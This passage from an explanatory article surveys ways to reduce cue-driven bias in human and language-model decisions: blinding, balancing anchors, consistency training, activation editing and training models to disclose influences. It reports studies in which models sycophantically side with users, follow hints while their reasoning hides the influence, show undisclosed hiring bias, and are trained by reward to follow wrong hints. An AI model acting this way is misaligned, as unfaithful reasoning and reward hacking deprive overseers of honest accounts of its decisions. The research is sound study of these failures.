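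In their preliminary decisions, prosecutors favoured charging in 68 percent of masked cases, but they eventually charged in 57 percent. About a third of all decisions changed between the two stages. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that the preliminary decisions may have been harsher because masking made suspects seem less like people, or because prosecutors expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence. California has since required prosecutors to adopt race-blind charging by 2025. Stanford Impact Labs' *Evaluating and Scaling Race-blind Charging* describes plans to run a randomised trial in up to a dozen offices and to have language models do the redaction.

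### A second pass that never sees the cue

Removal can be more thorough with a model. A model or program first rewrites the case without the cue, and then a fresh copy of the model judges only the rewritten text.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions that varied the person's race and gender and one version that gave neither. They measured how far the log-odds of a "yes" moved from the model's answer to the version without race or gender. A score of 0 means the model answers as if it didn't know the person's race or gender. A score of 3.85 could turn a 50 percent chance of "yes" into 98 percent, but would barely change an answer that was already almost certain.

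| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full case | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The full case and an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The full case and a request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case, then a cleaned version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| The full case and the answer of a copy that saw only the cleaned version | Below 1.34 | Below 3.85 |

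Asking the models to imagine not knowing the cue made their answers less like the ones they gave without it. Adding a version of the prompt with the cue removed to the same conversation eliminated any significant preference for one race or gender, but it shifted GPT-4.1 towards "yes" and Qwen towards "no" regardless of race or gender. A test that only compared groups would have missed these shifts.

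When given the blinded copy's answer, neither model significantly favoured any group. The scores in the last row are measured against that same answer, so the low values mainly show that models usually accept a blind answer when they receive one. A developer could use the copy's answer directly instead of passing it back to the model. The scores also don't measure whether the blind answers were good decisions.

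In that test, the researchers supplied the cleaned text. The models did worse when they could choose whether to consult a copy and had to write its prompt themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24 percent of cases and Qwen in 30 percent. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them, and Qwen did so in 78 percent. The models also sometimes omitted the question. It is therefore worth checking the cleaned text separately.

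Christian and Mazor also tested the models on 60 disputes between the user and someone else, such as roommates who disagreed about washing up. The blinded copy's prompt used "Person D" and "Person Q" in place of "me" and "them". Access to the blinded copy's verdict greatly reduced the models' bias towards the user but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 percent of the blind verdicts that favoured the user and 76 percent of those that didn't.

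Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly siding with the user. The models had seen the contrary verdict, but that doesn't show why they rejected it. The procedure still helps with disclosure because it records the cleaned prompt, the blind verdict and the final answer. A reader can see that the model overrode its copy's verdict even if its explanation never mentions whose side the user was on.

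### Opposite cues

Some cues can't be removed. For example, one of two options has to come first, and a court has to hear what sentence the prosecution wants. Balancing leaves the cue in and adds its opposite.

Suppose a model estimates 14 after a high anchor and 8 after a low one, for an average of 11. If its estimate without an anchor is 11, the anchors shifted it by 3 in each direction, and the average is unbiased. If its estimate without an anchor is 10, they shifted it up by 4 and down by 2, and the average is 1 too high. In general, the average is off by half the difference between the two shifts. Telling these cases apart requires the unanchored estimate, which would make the average unnecessary.

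Lou and Sun put both anchors into a single prompt in their 2024 experiment with forecasting questions. They tested this only on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The table gives its average answers to four of the twelve questions. (The answers with one prediction come from runs that also told the model to think step by step.)

| Question | No prediction | First prediction only | Second prediction only | Both predictions |
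|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68 | 75.7 | 60.9 | 68.5 |
| 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,078 |
| 11 | 16 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 22 |
| 6 | 234,700 | 522,600 | 381,525 | 453,543 |

On eight questions, including the first two in the table, one prediction was above the model's unanchored answer and the other was below it. With both predictions in the prompt, the model's answer was within 1 percent of the unanchored one. On the other four questions, both predictions pulled the answer up, and it ended 35 to 93 percent above the unanchored one.

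GPT-4 may have split the difference. On those four questions, its answer to the combined prompt was within 5 percent of the midpoint between its two single-prediction answers. This could also explain some of the successes. In the Ottawa example, the two predictions average 68°F, which was also the previous week's temperature given in the prompt. A model that averaged the predictions would give the same answer as one that ignored them and repeated that temperature. Balancing works in such cases because someone chose anchors that happened to surround the right reference point. A user with two asking prices for a house can't assume that they do, since both may be too high.

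Order is easier to balance because it can be exactly reversed. Christian and Mazor presented each dispute with the user's story first and then with it second, and averaged the results so that a preference for the first story would not be mistaken for a preference for the user.

A stricter rule suits a grading model that picks the better of two answers. The researcher runs each comparison in both orders and keeps the verdict only if the same answer wins both times. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a firm preference in 70 of 100 comparisons and picks whichever answer comes first in the other 30. The rule keeps the 70 and rejects the 30. If the model instead guesses at random in those 30, its two guesses will match by chance in about 15 of them, and the rule will keep those verdicts too.

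If a verdict stays the same after the answers are swapped, their order didn't decide it, but another cue could have. A model that favours longer answers, or answers with a prestigious label, will favour them in either position. The rejected comparisons also tend to be the close ones, so the remaining verdicts can make one set's advantage look larger than it is. Reporting the number of rejections helps readers account for this, and measures order's influence without relying on the model to mention it.

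### Many answers under the same cue

Averaging works well against random error. If one answer is too high by chance and another too low, their average will be closer to the truth. But if every answer comes from a prompt with the same high anchor, they all share its upward pull:

typical error of the average = √(bias² + spread² ÷ number of answers)

Suppose an anchor raises estimates by 4 on average, and the individual answers have a standard deviation of 3. The typical error is 5 for a single answer, 4.1 for the average of nine and 4.0 for the average of a hundred. Averaging more answers can never reduce the error below 4, and their close agreement may give a false impression of accuracy.

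Lou and Sun's averages over 30 runs still followed the predictions. Averaging often had little random error to remove, because in 78 of 108 sets of 30 runs without a prediction, GPT-4 or GPT-4o gave almost exactly the same number every time.

Taking the most common answer from repeated runs can increase a cue's effect. If a cue gives the wrong one of two options a 60 percent chance on each run, that option wins a vote of five runs 68 percent of the time and a vote of 25 runs 85 percent of the time. Voting across different models helps only if the cue affects them differently, and the six models in the triage study mostly made the same mistakes. Averaging can reduce the bias if the cue varies between runs, such as a high anchor in half and a low one in the rest. This is a form of balancing, and it works only to the extent that the opposing cues have equally strong effects.

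### Unknown cues, stand-ins and lost information

Removal and balancing both require someone to identify the cue first. Automated search can help, but it finds only cues that a language model proposes.

Other details can also reveal the one removed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a case involved a Black suspect, and measured how often they ranked a random case with a Black suspect above a random case without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.92 with the full report, 0.75 with the masked report and 0.63 with only the alleged offence. A human reader of the masked reports scored between 0.65 and 0.70, so prosecutors may notice less than the software did. A model that reads an application may notice more than a person would, and could respond to an applicant's fluent Spanish even after their ethnicity is deleted.

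Removing a partly relevant cue, such as a known diagnosis in a triage note, also removes useful information. The charging software left gender in the reports because gender can help a prosecutor judge whether both people started a fight. Blinding can even harm the people it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that an employer may make allowances for a setback on a minority applicant's record, but only if the employer knows the applicant belongs to a minority.

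Some forensic scientists defend the use of context on similar grounds, arguing that it makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes an analysis by Bill Thompson that challenges this. If irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. A confession may well be evidence of guilt, but the examiner's task is to compare the prints. If the confession tips the examiner towards a match, the jury will count it twice, first as a confession and again as part of fingerprint evidence that looks independent.

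## Training people and models to resist a cue or to disclose it

Removing or balancing a cue takes work on every new case and requires knowing what the cue is. Training is meant to change the person or model once, so that later cues affect their answers less or so that they disclose the effect when they explain their answers.

### One training session for people

Training often helps people only with the kind of problem they trained on. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, give the example of weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, reverse their preference between equivalent treatments when the treatments are described by mortality rates instead of survival rates.

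Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single session could have a broader effect. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases, which way each one pushes a judgment, and how to counter it, such as by considering other anchors. The game also led players to make these errors, told them how biased their choices had been, and let them practise. One experiment covered anchoring and two other biases, and the other covered three different ones, including confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

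The game reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent on another test 8 or 12 weeks later. The video reduced it by at least 19 percent both times. These figures cover several biases, so the reduction in anchoring alone may have been larger or smaller. Participants also had a good idea of what the tests measured, because they had just learned about those biases.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore measured the effect on a decision that students had no reason to connect with the training. They gave 290 graduate students a game about confirmation bias either before or after the students worked on a business case in one of their courses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* describes the case, in which a racing team must decide whether to compete. The story and payoffs favour racing, but the data show that the engine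 is almost certain to fail.

Students who had already played the game were 29 percent less likely to choose to race. This is a relative reduction, so if 70 in 100 untrained students chose to race, about 50 in 100 trained students would. The trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing, which suggests that the game changed how they examined the evidence. However, this is a single study, and the course timetable rather than random assignment determined who trained first.

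Neither study tested whether training makes people more likely to admit that a cue swayed them. It might, since training in the 2015 experiments reduced people's tendency to believe they are less biased than their peers. But people can accept that anchors affect them and still not notice when one does.

Doctors may benefit more from learning about diseases than from learning about biases. In the 2020 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, residents who knew the findings that separate similar diseases showed no tendency to repeat a diagnosis from a recent case. Teaching those findings to residents who don't know them could protect them too. But the experiment compared residents who already differed in knowledge, and those who knew more may also have been better diagnosticians in other ways.

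### Training a model to answer as if the cue were absent

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, imagines a person who defies it and adds details about that person. The researchers trained three models on 500 worked examples, and also had the models revise their own first answers using an exercise. Training alone had a small and inconsistent effect, and most of the reduction in stereotyping came from the guided revision. The tests measured stereotypes, for example in how models interpret pronouns, but did not include anchors or answer hints, so the method may not work on cues that involve no stereotype.

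Consistency training deals with cues more directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

1. The model answers a question without a cue, and the researchers save its reasoning and answer.
2. They add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. They choose the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes correct and the model doesn't learn to reject every suggestion.
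3. They train the model to produce the saved response when it receives the question with the cue.

Nobody has to know the right answer, because the model's own response without the cue serves as the target.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on only one cue, suggestions from a user, then tested it on that cue and eight others. For most of the cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, they measured how often the answer changed. A control model received the same amount of extra training on questions and responses without cues.

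| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black squares in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| An irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| A long argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

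The training nearly eliminated the effect of the cue it used and reduced the effect of most others. The average effect of the other cues fell by 16 points, but it also fell by 5 in the control model, so about 11 points came from training on the cue.

The training did not make the model less sensitive to the order of the options. Order is a difficult case for the method because every version of the question must list the options in some order. The trained model was also no more consistent when the researchers rephrased a question, so it had not learned to ignore irrelevant features in general.

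Disclosure did not improve. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that matched a cue and found that the model never named most types of cue as an influence. It disclosed the influence of a user's suggestion 4 percent of the time before training and never afterwards. This is to be expected, because the model learns to imitate reasoning that it wrote without the cue, and such reasoning can't mention it. Chua and colleagues describe the result as more faithful reasoning because the model's reasoning is now more consistent across prompts. But it is debiasing, and when a cue still sways the model, the reader is even less likely to find out.

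### Matching the network's internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated the procedure on newer models and compared it with a version that trains the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = average of (activation with the cue − original activation without the cue)²

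The average covers every layer of the network, but only the text at the end that both prompts share. The model learns only to process the question as it did when the cue was absent, and never sees a target answer.

The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested. Even a model that ignored the suggestion would sometimes choose that answer by mistake, so no model could be expected to reach 100 percent. The last column estimates the score of such a model, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

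| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations | If it ignored the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% | 97% |

By this estimate, training on outputs removed between 30 and 45 percent of the suggestion's effect. That reduction is useful but much smaller than in GPT-3.5, where the effect nearly disappeared. Training on activations worked about as well on the Gemma models but barely helped Gemini.

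Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed little when the models trained on their own responses. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90 to 66 percent and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

Both methods assume that the model behaves well without the cue. If it doesn't, training will make it consistently wrong. A model can also learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues found a sign of this when GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 52 to 45 percent on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes. Consistency training, like removing the cue, is the wrong remedy when the cue deserves some weight.

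### Hiring biases that return in realistic prompts

A model can pass a simple test for bias and still be biased in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, varying only the race or gender implied by each résumé. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

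In a plain version of the task, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the instructions still in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they gave a yes-or-no answer with Meta's details in the prompt.

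Asking those three models to reason before deciding removed the measurable gap, but it returned when the prompt told models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected nearly everyone.) Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, as in the later automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues.

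The phrases praising diversity in Meta's description of its culture can't be the main cause of the gaps, because the gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases. It is still unclear why ordinary company details bring the bias back.

The researchers looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's implied race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so the true rate of disclosure in this setting is probably below 5 percent.

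Karvonen and Marks then reduced the bias by editing the network's activations while it read the résumé. This requires access to the network itself, so they tested it on four open-weight models. They first gave each model many short texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction in the network's internal space that roughly tracks race or gender. At every layer and every word, they then changed the activation v to:

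v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, v·u measures how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose a résumé's activation lies at 2 along the race direction with one name and at 6 with another. The edit moves both activations to 4 along that direction and leaves the rest of each unchanged.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé gave no name and the only hint of race was membership in a college's alumni group. Deleting names would not have prevented that bias.

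The cost varied by model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU before and after the edit.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A loss of 3.7 points is substantial for a general-purpose model, but a company that uses a model only to screen applications might accept it. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Like removal and balancing, the edit works only on a cue that someone has identified, and it also needs texts in which that cue varies. It greatly reduces the cue's influence but doesn't make the remaining influence appear in the model's reasoning.

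### Training a model to admit the cue

Verbalisation training changes what the model writes about a cue without changing the cue's effect on the answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. They found questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to edit the reasoning Llama had written when it wasn't shown the hint, so that it gave the hint as the reason for switching answers. Llama was trained on these edited versions.

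Llama was trained on its ordinary reasoning for questions where the hint made no difference, so that it would not learn to attribute its answers to every hint. The hints in training were either black squares or an answer planted as the model's own. The tests used five other types of hint.

Turpin and colleagues tested whether the habit would survive later training that rewards a model for following hints. Like Chen and colleagues, they used reinforcement learning, which reinforces the answers that earn a reward. On 90 percent of the questions, they rewarded the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. They compared the result with a model that had first received consistency training and one that had received neither kind of earlier training.

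Their main measure is unmentioned influence, as a share of all answers to questions with a hint.

| Training before the rewards | Disclosure before rewards | Disclosure after | Unmentioned influence before rewards | Unmentioned influence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalisation training | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Before the models were rewarded for following hints, consistency training was the better remedy, because a model that rarely follows hints will rarely omit their influence from its reasoning. Afterwards, all three models followed hints at least 99 percent of the time, so only disclosure could distinguish them. A developer who is sure that later training won't reward following a cue might therefore prefer consistency training. But developers can rarely be sure, since a reward may unintentionally favour,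 for example, answers that agree with the user.

Disclosure rose from 43 to 94 percent, probably because the model already sometimes followed hints openly. Writing "the professor suggests B, so I choose B" earned the reward as reliably as inventing an argument for B, and the rewards reinforced the habit the model started with.

The model with 94 percent disclosure still gave the hinted wrong answer to nearly every question that contained a hint. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73 percent to 63 percent after both stages. The model without verbalisation training fell to 65 percent, so most of the loss came from the rewards.

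Developers can also avoid reinforcement learning by optimising the prompt instead. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, which searches for a better prompt and leaves the network unchanged. On tasks with an exploitable reward, including MMLU questions with hints, prompts that led a model to exploit the reward often described in detail how to do it. Models that had learned the exploit through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning, and generally only in passing. A developer can read the optimised prompt once, before using the model.

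### Counterfactual simulation training step by step

Verbalisation training relies on a grading model to decide whether the reasoning admits a cue's influence. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a more practical test, which is whether a reader could predict the model's answer without the cue. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Paired prompts.** They write each question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key. Every question has two options, so a switch can only go towards the cue or away from it.
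2. **Answers.** The model reasons through both versions and answers them.
3. **Prediction.** A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. A simulator that sees the answer but not the reasoning makes the same prediction, which shows how much the reasoning helped.
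4. **Rewriting.** If the reasoning misled the simulator, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites it to state how the cue affected the answer. The copy makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. The rewritten reasoning becomes a good example and the original a bad one.
5. **Training.** The model trains on both kinds of example, and the whole procedure repeats for up to six rounds.

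The training loss is:

loss = −R × log p(good example) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad example))

Here p is the probability that the model would write that reasoning and answer. The first term falls as the good example becomes more likely, and the second term rises as the bad example becomes more likely. A small constant in the second logarithm keeps it finite. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, so those examples have the most effect.

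Reasoning that wrongly attributes an answer to a cue would also mislead the simulator. The training therefore discourages false attributions as well as omissions, and the researchers score it with the G-mean, which penalises both.

The G-mean for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B rose by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other question sets. On one of these, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87 percent of influenced answers, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. Accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points.

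Prompting models to be open helped much less than the training did. The best prompt described the test to the model and told it not to leave out anything that could affect its answer. This prompt raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, while the training raised it by 36. Having GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer made little difference.

In a direct comparison on GPT-OSS-120B, the new method improved the G-mean by 27 points, while the earlier verbalisation training improved it by 5. Hase and Potts ran this comparison themselves, using the measure that their method trains for. Turpin and colleagues designed their verbalisation training as preparation for reinforcement learning, which then more than doubled the disclosure rate. The 5 points may therefore understate what verbalisation training can do, but the new method has a clear advantage as a single stage of training.

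### Open about the cue and still following it

A model trained this way may follow cues as much as it did before. Hase and Potts don't try to teach the model which evidence deserves weight. Their training cues changed about 35 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers on MMLU, and the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

In one example, the model had to answer how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A fake comment in the prompt marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model simply stated that this was the right answer. Afterwards, it worked out that the pull would double, noted that the comment "seems wrong physically", and chose the comment's answer anyway. The final answer is still wrong, but someone who reads the reasoning can now correct it.

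The cues' influence stayed constant partly because of how the training examples were weighted. The reasoning usually makes a difference to the simulator only when a cue has changed the answer, so giving those examples more weight also trains the model to give the cue's answer. Hase and Potts report that a weight above 5 can increase the cues' influence, while a lower weight can both reduce it and improve disclosure, so a developer who wants both effects could start with a lower weight.

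The method largely failed on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking an answer as incorrect. These changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as cues in favour of an option (18 percent compared with 22 percent). Training raised the G-mean from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against. With two options, arguing against A has the same effect as arguing for B, so the difference must lie in how the model reports the influence. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but still did not disclose these cues reliably on new questions. Hase and Potts suspect a general weakness with negation.

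In another experiment, the cue appeared only in the second version of the question, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue it hadn't seen would affect it. The model guessed which cue to discuss, and its explanations usually didn't help the simulator. Training on rewordings that could change almost anything about a question improved prediction by only about 2 points.

A model may need to recognise a detail as a possible influence before it can report it. Most of the training cues were easy to recognise, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. An applicant's first name or a patient's taste for juice cleanses is a less obvious influence. Running the trained models on paired résumés would test this explanation. On such résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 did not disclose the cue's influence in any of the 63 decisions that changed.
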